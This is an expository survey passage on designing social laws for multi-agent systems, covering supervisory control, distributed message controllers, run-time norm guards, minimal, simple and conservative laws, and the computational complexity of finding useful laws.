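Engineers have a detailed theory of supervisors that block moves at run time. Ramadge and Wonham founded this theory in the 1980s and survey it in *The Control of Discrete Event Systems* (1989). A *discrete event system* changes state only when an event occurs, such as a machine finishing a part or breaking down. Their basic model records the order of events but not their times.

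The designer divides the events into controllable ones, which the supervisor can disable, and uncontrollable ones, such as breakdowns, which it cannot. After each event, the supervisor uses the whole sequence so far to decide which events may come next, but it cannot make an event happen.

Suppose *K* is a set of acceptable sequences that contains every beginning of each of its sequences. A supervisor can limit the system to exactly the sequences in *K* if, whenever an uncontrollable event can follow a sequence in *K*, the extended sequence is also in *K*. If *K* fails this test, it still has a unique largest subset that passes, though this subset may be empty. The designer can therefore look for a single least restrictive supervisor.

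Ramadge and Wonham illustrate the method with a cat and a mouse in a maze of five rooms. The animals could stand for two vehicles in an automated factory. The cat starts in room 2 and the mouse in room 4. Each doorway admits only the cat or only the mouse, and the supervisor can open or close every doorway except one. The animals must never be in the same room, and it must always be possible for both to return to their starting rooms.

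The least restrictive supervisor lets either animal leave while both are in their starting rooms. If the cat leaves first, the supervisor shuts the mouse in room 4, and the cat may roam the rest of the maze. If the mouse leaves first, the supervisor shuts the cat in room 2, and the mouse may use rooms 0, 3 and 4.

A social law could not achieve this if each animal knew only which room it was in. The cat's only way out of room 2 leads into room 0, and the mouse has to pass through room 0 to get home. Without a clock or a view of each other, either might enter room 0 at any time, so the law would have to keep one of them at home permanently. The supervisor gives both animals more freedom because it can decide what one may do based on what the other has done. A law could do the same only if the animals could sense each other or see a signal, such as a light over the door.

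This also explains why there is often no single least restrictive law. In the game with nine laws, the bad result occurs only if agent 1 follows *b* and agent 2 follows *a*. A designer has to prohibit one of these choices in advance. If the agents chose one after the other, a supervisor could leave both choices open and then block whichever would complete the bad combination. Ramadge and Wonham note that even with supervisors, there can be no unique best solution when communication is delayed or events occur simultaneously.

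The supervisor's flexibility requires a large model. Computing the supervisor takes polynomial time in the number of states, but this number grows exponentially with the number of components. Ten machines with three states each have 3^10 = 59,049 combined states. Designers can often reduce the work by building a separate supervisor for each requirement. In an example with three machines and a buffer, a set of small supervisors has the same effect as a single supervisor with 96 states.

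Incomplete observation makes supervisors more restrictive. In another example, two vehicles use a one-way track with four sections, and the detectors miss one of the moves between sections. The vehicle behind has to wait at the station until the one in front enters the last section, even though the track between them may have been clear for some time.

### Does a supervisor change what an action does?

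Shoham and Tennenholtz argue that supervisory control differs crucially from their own theory. A supervisor, they say, limits which events occur but leaves the effect of each event unchanged, whereas a social law that restricts the other agents also changes what an action can lead to. They quote Ramadge and Wonham, who write that their survey treats the components of a system as independent and any interaction between them as part of the control constraint.

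In Ramadge and Wonham's model, the current state of the system and the next event determine the new state, with or without a supervisor. For example, if a cat is in room 0 and a mouse enters, they meet. The supervisor can prevent the mouse from entering at that moment, but it can't change what happens if the mouse enters.

However, a social law also leaves the results of actions unchanged if the description covers the whole system. In the full table of configurations and joint actions, two robots that enter the same square collide whether or not a law forbids it. The law changes the result of an action only in a description that leaves out the other agents' states and choices. The maze can be described this way too. If we know only that the mouse goes from room 3 to room 0, it may end up alone or with the cat when every door is open, but under the supervisor it ends up alone. Much of the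 contrast therefore comes from how the two theories describe a system.

The theories treat simultaneous moves differently. In Ramadge and Wonham's basic model, events occur one at a time, so no result depends on what another component does at the same moment. On the four-square grid, both robots move at once, so a designer using that model would have to represent each pair of moves as a single event.

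Supervisors and social laws also serve different users. A programmer who plans for one robot under a social law needs to predict results from that robot's point of view, while the designer of a supervisor works with the whole system and does not need such predictions. Moses and Tennenholtz suggest that designers of discrete event systems could also work in two stages, first setting general rules and then determining each component's behaviour within them.

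### Rules enforced by a software layer

Minsky and Ungureanu combine a law fixed in advance with enforcement at run time. In their system, every agent has its own *controller*, a trusted program that handles all the messages the agent sends and receives under the law. Unlike a central controller, this program doesn't plan. All the controllers hold the same law, and each applies it to a message using only that message and a small record about its own agent.

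Their main example is a database that many clients share. A client may send a query only if it has a positive budget, and each query reduces the budget by one. A regulator hands out budgets, and clients may pass on part of theirs. Each client has a controller that tracks its budget and doesn't forward a query if the budget is zero. The controller can apply this rule without consulting any other client, and even if no other clients exist.

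A central coordinator could enforce the same policy, but every message would have to pass through it. Minsky and Ungureanu estimate that with *n* agents and an even flow of messages, separate controllers could together handle 500*n* messages a second, while the coordinator could handle 500. Over a long-distance network, where a message takes about 100 milliseconds, a controller on each agent's own computer would add about 2 percent to the delay, while a coordinator would double it. These figures assume faster controllers than the ones Minsky and Ungureanu had built. If agents might tamper with controllers on their own computers, the controllers have to run elsewhere, which adds about twice the original delay.

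A new agent obtains a controller and then applies to a secretary program, which supplies the law and the agent's initial record. The secretary takes no part in later messages between members. The law can also trigger actions by itself. In an extended version of the example, a client that has made no query for ten seconds loses its budget to the regulator, and if a budget transfer fails because the recipient's controller is down, the sender gets the budget back.

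This kind of enforcement covers only messages. A controller can block a query, but it can stop a robot from driving down the left side of a corridor only if the robot's motor accepts commands solely through the controller. *Bracing Heterogeneous Distributed Systems via Built-in Frameworks* (Minsky, 2014) extends control over messages to an entire system and its exchanges with its environment, again without relying on the components' code.

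### What run-time guards cannot enforce

Alechina, Bulling and colleagues (2015) prove in *Practical Run-Time Norm Enforcement with Bounded Lookahead* that blocking moves at run time has limits that no amount of computing power can remove. They define a *guard* as a function that takes a system's history and returns the states allowed next. A norm is a requirement on infinite runs. A guard enforces a norm *perfectly* if it excludes all runs that violate the norm and no others.

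In one example, a system starts in state *s0*. At each step it can stay there or move to *s1*, where it remains forever. The norm requires the system to reach *s1* eventually. A guard that always permits another step in *s0* allows the system to stay there forever, which violates the norm. A guard that forces a move to *s1* after, say, ten steps prevents this, but it also excludes runs that would have reached *s1* after eleven. Looking further ahead doesn't help, because waiting one more step never violates the norm by itself.

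A guard that looks far enough ahead can perfectly enforce norms that only exclude bad states. Suppose one branch leads unavoidably to a forbidden state after three steps, while another is safe. A guard that looks only two steps ahead permits the dangerous branch, and one step later it has no safe move left to permit. Alechina and colleagues show that a designer can compute in advance all the states from which a violation is unavoidable, so that the guard only has to check whether the next state is on this list. This moves much of the work off-line, as with a social law.

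The negative result doesn't by itself favour laws over guards, because a law that prohibits waiting longer than ten steps excludes the same harmless runs. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz's liveness goals avoid the difficulty because they require only that an agent be able to reach a state. In the example, the agent can move to *s1* at any time, so even the empty law satisfies the goal. Alechina and colleagues see an advantage in guards, which can take the history into account and so generally leave agents more freedom than removing transitions from the system at design time does.

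### Is a law just central control at an earlier time?

Making a social law is central control done in advance, since one designer decides for every agent. If the law is as strict as the clockwise law on the four-square grid, the agents have no more choice than they would under a controller.

A social law is designed centrally, but each robot carries it out on its own. Once the robots have the law, they don't have to report their positions or wait for orders, and they can keep working if the designer's computer breaks down. Under a rule such as keeping to the right, the designer never learns where the robots are going. A controller that plans their routes has to know every destination, which the owners may not want to reveal.

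Distributing the law still requires some centralisation. Moses and Tennenholtz treat the law as *common knowledge*: every agent knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. An agent doesn't know which lawful plan each of the others is following. Common knowledge is more than a robot needs to rely on its own plan. It is enough for the robot to know that all the others will obey the law, whatever they believe about one another. But the others can only obey a law they know, so somebody has to ensure that all the agents receive the same one.

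Keeping every agent on the same law is hardest when the law changes. If a designer replaces the clockwise law with an anticlockwise one and only one of the two robots receives the update in time, they collide on the next step. Under central control, the designer could change one program without updating the robots. Minsky and Ungureanu's controllers reduce this danger by attaching a short code, computed from the text of the law, to every message. A controller accepts a message only if the code matches that of its own law, so agents with different versions can't interact by mistake. This check doesn't protect robots that meet in a corridor without exchanging messages.

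### When a law is the worse choice

Moses and Tennenholtz acknowledge that designers can't always anticipate every situation. If somebody leaves a ladder on the right side of a corridor, robots that must keep right can't get past, while a central controller could send them around it one at a time. The designer could add an exception for obstacles, but the robots would then need a way to decide who may use the free side. Preventing a conflict can also take more effort than resolving it. If two robots need the same tool once a year, it is easier for one to ask the other than for both to follow a timetable every day.

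A law may also be unsuitable if the designer doesn't know what the agents will be like. A first-come, first-served rule at a junction is useless to a new robot without sensors, whereas a controller that tracks all robots could still tell it when to go. Shoham and Tennenholtz began to study experimentally whether agents in such systems could arrive at a law by trial and error. However, the agents could not rely on a law until they had settled on it.

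Tasks that need joint action are difficult for another reason. Shoham and Tennenholtz mention objects that take two robots to lift. Both robots have to be at the same place at the same time, so keeping them out of each other's way isn't enough. A law can oblige robots to help, but if it obliges every idle robot in the building, dozens may turn up. If it obliges only the nearest one, the robots need messages or a coordinator to find out which one that is. Moses and Tennenholtz present their approach as suited to loosely connected agents with separate goals that change over time, and regard research on roles and communication for a common goal as complementary.

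### Rules for negotiation as part of a law

Agents that negotiate also need rules. They must share a language and a protocol and know when to use them. Moses and Tennenholtz therefore argue that a comprehensive social system must include a component that specifies how agents handle the conflicts it doesn't prevent. They list negotiation, deals and methods for reaching consensus as possible components.

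In the token system in *Rules of the Road*, for example, the cars exchange requests while driving but never have to discuss how to settle a dispute.

A law can also leave part of a decision to a signal. Sun and Robaldo consider two drivers who meet at a single-lane bridge. If one drives on and the other yields, the first receives a payoff of 5 and the second receives 1. If both yield, each receives 4, and if both drive on, each receives nothing. A random device chooses with equal probability between red for both drivers, green for the first only, and green for the second only. The law requires a driver to yield on red and drive on green. Each driver receives 10/3 on average, whereas a fixed rule favouring one side of the bridge would always give one driver 5 and the other 1. Each driver must see only their own signal, because a driver who knew that both signals were red would do better by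 driving on.

A law can also make the remaining negotiations easier. Moses and Tennenholtz prove a result implying that, if agents can get into arbitrary conflicts, finding a compromise will sometimes take more computation than they can manage. They want the designer to exclude such situations as far as possible, so that agents mostly face conflicts they can resolve.

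## Minimal laws and simple laws

Even a small system can have several useful laws. The game with the plans *a* and *b* has five if the bad result breaks a safety goal, and a warehouse will usually have many more. In 1998, Fitoussi and Tennenholtz noted that nobody had proposed a criterion for choosing among useful laws. They suggested *minimality*, which means prohibiting no more than necessary. In their longer article of 2000, they added *simplicity*, which means requiring agents to distinguish as few kinds of state as possible.

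### The ring of stations

Fitoussi and Tennenholtz develop both ideas with robots on a ring of stations, which could be an assembly line. At each step, a robot moves one station clockwise or counterclockwise, or stays where it is. Robots collide if they are at the same station. Each robot must be able to reach every station, and it can see whether the two stations ahead of it and the two behind it are occupied.

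A law that makes every robot always move clockwise is useful, but under it a robot has to keep moving even when there is no other robot nearby. A less restrictive law always permits a clockwise move and has only two prohibitions:

- A robot may not stay where it is if another robot is directly behind it.
- A robot may not move back unless both stations behind it are free.

Suppose there are six stations, numbered clockwise, with robots at stations 1, 2 and 5:

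| Robot at | Directly behind | Two stations behind | Permitted moves | Next station |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6, free | 5, occupied | stay, clockwise | 1 or 2 |
| 2 | 1, occupied | 6, free | clockwise | 3 |
| 5 | 4, free | 3, free | back, stay, clockwise | 4, 5 or 6 |

The robots have two, one and three permitted moves, so there are 2 × 1 × 3 = 6 joint moves. All six are safe, because no station appears twice in the last column. Without a law there would be 27 joint moves, nine of which would end in a collision.

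The law is safe in every other configuration too. A robot can end a step at station 3 by staying there, by moving clockwise from station 2 or by moving back from station 4. The robot at station 4 may move back only if stations 2 and 3 are both free, so no other robot can end that step at station 3. The robot at station 3 may stay only if station 2 is free. At most one robot can therefore end up at station 3, and the same reasoning applies to every station. Each robot can still reach its goals because it may always move clockwise.

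A useful law is *minimal* if no other useful law contains only some of its prohibitions and no new ones. The ring law passes this test because every move it prohibits could collide with a move it permits:

- If a robot stayed with another directly behind it, the one behind could move clockwise into the same station.
- If a robot moved back while the station two behind it was occupied, the robot there could move clockwise into the station between them.
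- If a robot moved back while only the station directly behind it was occupied, the robot there could stay.

A law that permitted any of these moves, along with everything the ring law permits, would therefore no longer be safe.

The extra freedom helps when a robot's goals change. If an owner tells a robot to wait at a station for a part, the robot can try to do so under the minimal law, but not under the always-clockwise law. The robot may not be able to stay even under the minimal law, because it has to move on if another robot comes up behind it. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz also expect less restrictive laws to be easier to enforce. They acknowledge that flexibility matters little in some systems.

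There are often several minimal laws. On the ring, exchanging "clockwise" and "back" gives another minimal law, and the definition gives no reason to prefer either. A minimal law also need not have the fewest prohibitions of all useful laws, since the definition compares it only with looser versions of itself.

For robots that move continuously, designers often use a *contract*, a condition on each robot's own behaviour that keeps the group safe if every robot meets it. Li and colleagues write that the effect of the choice of contract on the robots' freedom "is not well understood".

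### A minimal law for reaching agreement

Relaxing a law can also change which agents influence the outcome. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz show this with the network processes that must all hold the same value, 0 or 1, at time *T*. Each process starts with a value and can broadcast it, and at least one must send a message. If every process that sends in the first round with any messages started with the same value, all processes must hold that value at *T*.

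One useful law appoints a "general", which broadcasts its value in the first round. The other processes adopt this value and may not change it. The minimal law lets any process broadcast first, provided it sends its own starting value. If no process has broadcast by time *T* − 1, the general must do so. At time *T*, every process adopts the majority value among the first messages, or 0 if there is a tie. For example, if three processes broadcast first, in the same round, and send 1, 1 and 0, every process adopts 1.

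The strict law lets only the general decide, while the minimal law leaves the decision to the processes that communicate first and lets each process hold whatever value suits its work until time *T*. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz consider the minimal law closer to the purpose of the requirements, although the strict law meets them as written.

### Can a prohibition be dropped?

A designer could look for a minimal law by starting with any useful law and dropping prohibitions one at a time, as long as the law stays useful. This works if there are only safety goals, but liveness goals can make it fail.

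Suppose two robots report to a base by radio. A loud signal always gets through, but a quiet one gets through only if the other robot is quiet too. A law that requires both robots to be quiet is useful. If the designer lets only one robot be loud, the other can no longer be sure of getting through. If the designer drops both prohibitions, each robot can guarantee its goal by being loud. The original law is therefore not minimal, even though neither prohibition can be dropped alone.

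Even testing a single prohibition can be difficult. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz prove that this problem is *NP-hard*, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. Their proof uses a planning problem from Safra and Tennenholtz's *On Planning while Learning*, in which an agent has to reach a goal without knowing which of several possible ways its environment behaves. For example, a doctor may know the possible injuries but not which of them the patient has. A treatment that helps with one injury may do lasting harm with another, so the doctor needs a plan that includes learning enough before taking that risk.

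Fitoussi and Tennenholtz turn this into a question about laws by giving agent 2 a choice between two actions at the start. The first takes both agents straight to their goals. The second sends agent 1 into the uncertain environment and lets agent 2 choose how that environment behaves, while agent 2 still reaches its goal. A law that prohibits the second action is useful. The designer can drop the prohibition only if agent 1 has a plan that reaches its goal however the environment behaves. Any method for deciding whether the designer can drop it would therefore also decide whether such a plan exists.

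The problem is difficult partly because the plan may have to branch with every observation. However, Safra and Tennenholtz show that if the designer can list all the states and possible behaviours, a successful plan, if one exists, has a short description that a computer can check quickly. A designer who thinks a prohibition is unnecessary can then propose a plan that works without it and have a computer check the plan, though finding one may be hard.

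### When each agent already has a plan

The task becomes much easier if the designer already has a plan for each agent, and the goal is that each can follow its own. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz give an algorithm for two agents with known starting states. To find the prohibitions for agent 1, it assumes that agent 2 follows its plan, and goes through the steps in order:

1. List the states agent 1 could be in at this step.
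2. For each of these states, try every action agent 1 could take.
3. If the action would throw agent 2 off its plan, prohibit it. Otherwise permit it, and add the resulting state to the list for the next step.

The algorithm then does the same for agent 2. It examines each combination of state and action at most once for each agent, so it runs in polynomial time.

For example, in the ring with six stations, robot 1 might start at station 1 and robot 2 at station 4, each with a plan to keep moving clockwise. In the first step, robot 2 moves to station 5, which robot 1 can't reach yet, so robot 1 may make any move. In the second step, robot 2 moves to station 6, so the algorithm prohibits robot 1 from staying at station 6 or moving back to it from station 1. The robots need a clock but no sensors to follow the resulting law, which is valid only for these starting positions. When Fitoussi and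 Tennenholtz include what a robot can see as part of its state, they obtain a law similar to the minimal ring law.

If the plans are fixed, the algorithm doesn't have to search for an alternative plan, and it can judge each action separately, because giving other agents more freedom can never help a fixed plan. But the designer has to supply two plans that already work together, and the law preserves only those plans.

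### Simple laws

On a country road with one lane in each direction, the law might let a driver use the other lane to overtake if there is no oncoming vehicle. This law is safe as long as drivers can see far enough. At night, with weak headlamps, a driver may not be able to tell whether a car is coming. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz suggest that a ban on overtaking would then be better. The ban gives drivers less freedom, but they can obey it without seeing what is coming.

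A law's simplicity depends on how it groups an agent's states. Two states belong to the same group if the law permits exactly the same actions in both. A law that forbids overtaking only when a vehicle is oncoming separates "oncoming vehicle" from "clear road", while a ban on all overtaking puts both in one group. One law is simpler than another if it merges some of the other law's groups without splitting any. A useful law is *simple* if no other useful law is simpler.

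Robots with cheaper sensors can follow simple laws, and a sensor failure is less likely to make a robot break them. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz also expect agents to learn such laws faster and designers to describe them more briefly. But the definition doesn't measure how hard it is to tell the groups apart. A law with only two groups may still need a good sensor if one group is "a robot exactly two stations behind".

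A law that dictates every move can still be too complicated by this standard. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz describe robots that follow a winding path through a grid by driving forward, turning left and turning right. The law they follow has three groups of states, one for each action. Replacing every left turn with three right turns reduces the groups to two. A left turn then takes three steps instead of one, so the robots have to start far enough apart.

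Finding simple laws can be hard too. The simplest laws permit an agent the same set of actions in every state. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz prove that deciding whether a useful law of this kind exists is NP-hard, even with two agents and one goal each. Their proof encodes the problem of setting variables to true or false so that every statement in a set is true. Each action represents setting one variable to true or to false. Permitting the same actions in every state amounts to choosing one value for each variable, and the agents can reach their goals only if these choices are consistent and make every statement true.

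The problem is manageable if agents have few actions in common across their states and if other agents can make an action fail but not otherwise change its result. With ten such actions, a computer can test all 2^10 = 1,024 sets of them when looking for a law that applies to all agents alike.

### No law on the ring is both minimal and simple

The always-clockwise law is simple because it has a single group of states, which leaves nothing to merge. It isn't minimal, because a designer could safely let a robot stay when no robot is directly behind it. The minimal ring law isn't simple, because requiring a clockwise move in all three of its groups merges them into one and gives a useful law. The three groups correspond to the three robots in the six-station example, where one robot may only move clockwise, one may also stay and one may do anything.

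No other law on the ring is both minimal and simple. Any useful law with more than one group can be simplified to "always move clockwise", so a simple law must permit the same actions in every state. If it permits two or more actions, robots can collide. For example, if every robot may either stay or move clockwise, one can run into another that has stayed. If the law permits only one action, that action must be moving, because robots that always stay never reach their goals. But a law requiring constant movement in one direction isn't minimal.

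On a grid, a law can be both minimal and simple. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz prove this for a variant of one of Shoham and Tennenholtz's traffic laws for mobile robots. The robots start on the border and know only their own position. They move right along the bottom row, up or left through the interior, and down the first column. The table shows the permitted moves on a 4 by 4 grid. The numbers are steps from the bottom left corner.

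| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 4 | 9, down | 8, left | 7, left | 6, left |
| Row 3 | 10, down | 7, up | 6, up or left | 5, up or left |
| Row 2 | 11, down | 6, up | 5, up or left | 4, up or left |
| Row 1 | 0, right | 1, right | 2, right | 3, up |

Every permitted move takes a robot to a cell with the next number, and 0 follows 11. Each number appears exactly once on the border, so robots that start there in different cells have different numbers. They all advance by one at each step, so their numbers stay different and no two can be in the same cell. Up to twelve robots can use this grid.

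The numbers also show why the law is minimal. If a robot stayed or made any other prohibited move, it would end the step in a cell with the wrong number. Another robot might be due to have that number and could lawfully enter the same cell. Since the law has to work for every starting position on the border, the designer can't permit any of these moves.

The law has five groups of states: up, down, left, right, and "up or left". To prove that it is simple, Fitoussi and Tennenholtz go through the possible ways of merging two groups. For example, the top row and the first column can't share the instruction "left", because a robot in the first column would leave the grid. If they shared "down", no robot could reach the top left corner. On the ring, the same instruction works everywhere, but the edges of the grid make this impossible.

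### The fewest banned actions

Shi and Naumov reduce the search for a law with the fewest prohibitions to a well-known problem about sets. Their example is again the three factories that kill the fish if they all discharge on the same day.

One useful law gives each factory its own day and bans it from discharging on the other two, which makes six bans. But the river can absorb waste from two factories a day, so three bans are enough: factory A is banned on day 1, factory B on day 2 and factory C on day 3. The three-ban law is minimal because dropping any ban would let all three factories discharge on the same day.

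Shi and Naumov treat each prohibited outcome as the set of actions that produce it. A useful law in their sense must ban at least one action from each set, so finding the smallest such law is the *hitting set* problem, also known as vertex cover in hypergraphs. The river example has three sets, one for each day, and they don't overlap, so a useful law needs at least three bans.

If the sets do overlap, a minimal law can have many more bans than the smallest law. Suppose the fish die whenever a large factory discharges on the same day as any of ten small ones. A law that bans the ten small factories from discharging is minimal, because dropping any one ban would put the fish at risk again. But banning only the large factory would also protect them.

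Finding the smallest law is NP-hard. A simple approximation method takes a prohibited outcome that is still possible, bans every action in it, and repeats until no prohibited outcome is possible. Any useful law must ban at least one action from each outcome the method picks, so with n agents the method bans at most n times as many actions as necessary. For the river, it bans all nine actions, exactly three times as many as necessary, and no factory can discharge. The designer can then drop unnecessary bans one at a time, because the definition covers only safety.

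Shi and Naumov (2025) proved that guaranteeing any factor below the number of agents is NP-hard, assuming the Unique Games Conjecture, a then unproven statement about how hard it is to approximate certain problems. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, reports that OpenAI released an AI proof of the conjecture in October 2026, with a computer-checked version. The result therefore no longer needs that assumption. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) also lists a direct proof for ordinary vertex cover, which corresponds to the case of two agents, where the limit is a factor of two.

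This limit is discouraging with fifty agents, but it applies to the worst case. If every bad outcome comes from a pair of actions that clash whatever the other agents do, a law that leaves every agent something to do must ban at least one action from each pair. A designer can then apply the approximation method to these pairs alone, and it bans at most twice the minimum number of actions needed.

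However, laws with the same number of bans can distribute them differently. In the river example, 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 useful laws have three bans, and three of these laws ban the same factory every day. A designer can avoid this problem by starting from the law with six bans and only dropping bans, because every factory then keeps at least the day it already had. Shi and Naumov favour improving an existing law in this way because actions that were lawful remain lawful. They also note that the approximation methods work if some bans count more than others, so a designer can give a higher weight to bans that would do more harm.

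### Laws that always leave someone responsible

Shi and Naumov use the name *gap-free* for the looser laws that leave the factories room to negotiate. Such a law may permit a bad outcome but ensures that at least one agent is responsible whenever it happens. An agent can be responsible in two ways:

- It is *legally* responsible if it broke the law.
- It is *counterfactually* responsible if nobody broke the law, but it had a lawful action that would have prevented the bad outcome whatever lawful actions the others took.

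For the river, a single ban is enough, such as forbidding factory A to discharge on day 1. Factories B and C can then each save the fish by discharging on day 1, whatever the other does. If all three discharge on day 1, factory A is responsible because it broke the law. If they all discharge on day 2 or all on day 3, factories B and C are responsible because each could have chosen day 1. Without a ban, no factory has a safe day, so none would be responsible if the fish died.

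Factory A, the factory with the ban, bears the least responsibility under this law. It may discharge only on day 2 or day 3, and neither day is safe for it, so it is never responsible as long as it obeys the law. Factories B and C have more freedom, but each must give up some of it if the negotiations fail.

The criterion depends heavily on what the agents can do. If every factory could store its waste, even the empty law would be gap-free, because each could always prevent the disaster by not discharging. In general, a law that isn't useful is gap-free whenever at least one agent has a safe action under it. A single agent may therefore bear all the responsibility for lawful disasters, however inconvenient its safe action is.

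Gap-free laws suit harms that the responsible agent can repair or pay for. They are less suitable for collisions that injure people, where preventing the harm matters more than finding someone responsible afterwards. They are also not much easier to design than useful laws. Every useful law is gap-free, and a designer looking for the smallest gap-free law also has to consider, for each agent and action, which bans would make that action safe. Shi and Naumov give an approximation whose factor is again the number of agents. They prove that with three or more agents, guaranteeing any factor smaller than the number of agents minus one is NP-hard.

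### Changing existing rules as little as possible

Designers often have to improve a system that people already use. Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge, in *Conservative Social Laws* (2012), argue that people are more likely to accept a law that changes little. They call a law *conservative* if it achieves the designer's objective with the smallest change to the current situation. The objective can be any statement in a logic that describes how the system may develop over time, so it need not be usefulness.

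The simplest way to measure how much a law changes a system is to count the state transitions it removes. Ågotnes and colleagues compare this measure to Fitoussi and Tennenholtz's minimality. Counting can miss what matters to the people affected, however. In Ågotnes and colleagues' example, an administrator lends a laptop to a director or to one of three teachers. The director may return it or keep it for another period, and the designer wants a rule that makes it certain which will happen.

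One law could require the director to return the laptop, and another could require the director to keep it. Each removes a single transition, so they are equally conservative if we only count the transitions removed. But under the second law, nobody else can use the laptop once the director has it.

Ågotnes and colleagues therefore also consider measures based on *features*, which are properties of the system that people don't want to lose. In the example, the most important feature is that the laptop can get back to the administrator. The law that requires the director to return it keeps this feature, so it is the more conservative. The designer can count the lost features or rank them by importance. The ranked measure compares laws only by the most important feature each one loses, so a law that loses every minor feature is better than one that loses a single major one.

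The count of removed transitions can also be too high. A law that forbids the administrator to hand the laptop directly to one particular teacher removes a transition. But the teachers can pass the laptop among themselves, so the law changes nothing if all that matters is whether the teachers, the director or the administrator has it. Before counting, Ågotnes and colleagues therefore merge states that their logic can't distinguish. Finding the most conservative law is NP-hard under any of their measures.

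Fitoussi and Tennenholtz consider loosening a law only in ways that protect programs already in use, so that every plan that guaranteed its goal before the change still does so afterwards. A law is *minimally preserving* if the designer can't loosen it further in this way. Every minimal law is minimally preserving, but the reverse isn't true. In the game with the plans *a* and *b*, for example, allowing agent 1 to follow *b* may stop the plan agent 2's programmer chose from working, even though another plan still works.

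None of these methods covers every reform. Conservative laws, as Ågotnes and colleagues define them, only add restrictions, while minimally preserving laws and Shi and Naumov's reductions deal only with removing them. Switching from driving on the left to driving on the right requires adding one restriction and removing another. Ågotnes and colleagues suggest extending their measures to changes that add new possibilities, which would be a step towards comparing such reforms.

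## How hard it is to find a useful law

Designers need a law that works before they can relax it or look for one with fewer bans, and they can't simply prohibit everything, because agents have goals to reach. Shoham and Tennenholtz call finding such a law the *useful social law problem*. The designer knows the agents' states and actions, the focal states, and how each possible law would change the results of each action. The designer must find a law under which an agent can get from any focal state to any other, or report that no such law exists.

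Trying every law takes too long even for small systems. Suppose an agent has 20 states with five actions in each, and the law must allow at least one action in every state. Each state then has 31 possible sets of allowed actions, so there are 31^20, or about 7 × 10^29, possible laws.

Shoham and Tennenholtz prove that the problem is NP-complete, so a method that always avoids a long search is unlikely to exist. A problem is in *NP* if a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. It is *NP-complete* if every other problem in NP can also be translated into it, so that a polynomial-time method for it would yield one for every problem in NP. Nobody has found such a method.

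### From a logical formula to a law

The proof translates an NP-complete problem, *3-SAT*, into a question about laws. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "x or y or not z". Each clause contains three *literals*, which are variables or their negations. The problem is to decide whether each variable can be set to true or false so that every clause contains at least one true literal.

Shoham and Tennenholtz's method turns a formula with three clauses into an agent with four states, one for each clause and a final one. The agent has an action for each literal. In each clause's state, only the actions for that clause's literals can take the agent to the next state, and each works only if the law bans the action for the opposite literal. One further action always takes the agent back to state 1.

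| State | Clause | Actions that can lead to the next state | Ban that each action needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x or y or not z | x, y, not z | not x, not y, z |
| 2 | not x or y or z | not x, y, z | x, not y, not z |
| 3 | not x or not y or not z | not x, not y, not z | x, y, z |

The focal states are 1 and 4, so a useful law must let the agent get through all three clauses. A plan can't use *x* in state 1 and *not x* in state 2, because the action *x* works only if the law bans *not x*.

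We can satisfy this formula by making x and y true and z false. The corresponding law bans *not x*, *not y* and *z*. The agent can then take *x* in state 1, *y* in state 2 and *not z* in state 3. We can also turn any useful law into a satisfying assignment by making true the literals that a successful plan uses as actions. These literals never contradict one another, and every clause contains one of them.

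Each clause rules out one of the eight ways to set x, y and z, so if the formula contained all eight possible clauses on these variables, no law would be useful. A method that solved every useful social law problem quickly would therefore solve every 3-SAT problem quickly, including those with 50 variables and about 10^15 ways to set them.

This result is about the worst case. In the proof, each step the agent takes forward depends on a separate ban. Few robots are like that, so a designer may still find a law for a particular warehouse quickly.

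### Conditions that make the search manageable

Shoham and Tennenholtz look for conditions that rule out such hard cases. They first limit the number of transitions that can change any one state to about log *n*, where *n* is the number of states. This isn't enough by itself, because the agent in the proof already has only a few transitions per state. But the problem becomes polynomial if three more conditions hold:

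- The number of focal states is no larger than some fixed constant.
- Between any two focal states, there is a lawful plan that always passes through the same sequence of states.
- This plan takes at most about log *n* / log log *n* steps.

The method in their proof lists all short paths between the focal states and the bans each path needs. It then looks for one path for each journey such that all the bans are compatible. If we ignore constant factors, an agent with 1,024 states may have ten transitions per state and plans of three steps, which gives only 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 paths from each focal state.

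Dropping any of the three conditions without adding another makes the problem NP-complete again. The agent built from a formula shows why plans must be short. It has two focal states and its moves are entirely predictable, but its plan needs a step for every clause.

For the other two conditions, Shoham and Tennenholtz arrange the clauses along the branches of a tree, so that every path from the root is short. If there can be many focal states, they make the end of every branch a focal state, so the agent must be able to get past all the clauses to reach them all. If plans may be unpredictable, the root can be the only focal state, but the agent can't control which branch it enters, so it must be prepared for all of them.

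The conditions are strict for robots that move around a building. A grid of 32 by 32 cells has 1,024 cells, but a trip across it can take 62 steps, far more than three. A polynomial-time search can also be slow. If each journey has 1,000 possible paths, two focal states give a million combinations to consider, while five focal states, with 20 journeys between them, give 10^60.

Shoham and Tennenholtz also find a polynomial method for *modular* agents that doesn't depend on these conditions. A modular agent's state consists of about log *n* components, such as a robot's orientation and the position of its arm, and each component has only a few possible values. An action's effect on each component must depend on only a few laws. For example, a robot's movement might depend on some traffic laws but not on a law requiring robots to shut windows after opening them. These restrictions leave few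 enough possible laws for a computer to test them all.

### Many goals

Moses and Tennenholtz study the same question for *dependent automata*, a model in which each agent has its own states and restrictions, and the configuration and joint action determine what happens next. They prove that finding a law under which every agent can guarantee each of its goals is NP-complete when the number of agents is fixed at two or more.

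In their proof, two agents act only once. Each agent has a goal for every clause of a formula, and an action names a clause and one of its literals, for example "clause 2, y". Both agents fail if they name opposite literals, or different literals for the same clause. Otherwise, each reaches the goal for the clause it named. Neither knows which clause the other will choose, so the law has to select one literal for each clause, with no two opposite. Limiting plans to a single step therefore doesn't make the problem easy if the agents have many goals.

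The same authors show that the number of goals also matters in the payoff version, where the designer chooses which strategies to permit. This version is NP-complete in general but solvable in polynomial time if the number of goals has a fixed limit. The law needs to permit only one strategy with a high enough payoff for each goal, so the designer can choose one strategy per goal, prohibit the rest, and test the result. Prohibiting the rest does no harm, because it only reduces the strategies an agent has to be prepared for from others. With 100 strategies and three goals, there are at most a million selections to test, but with thirty goals there are up to 10^60.

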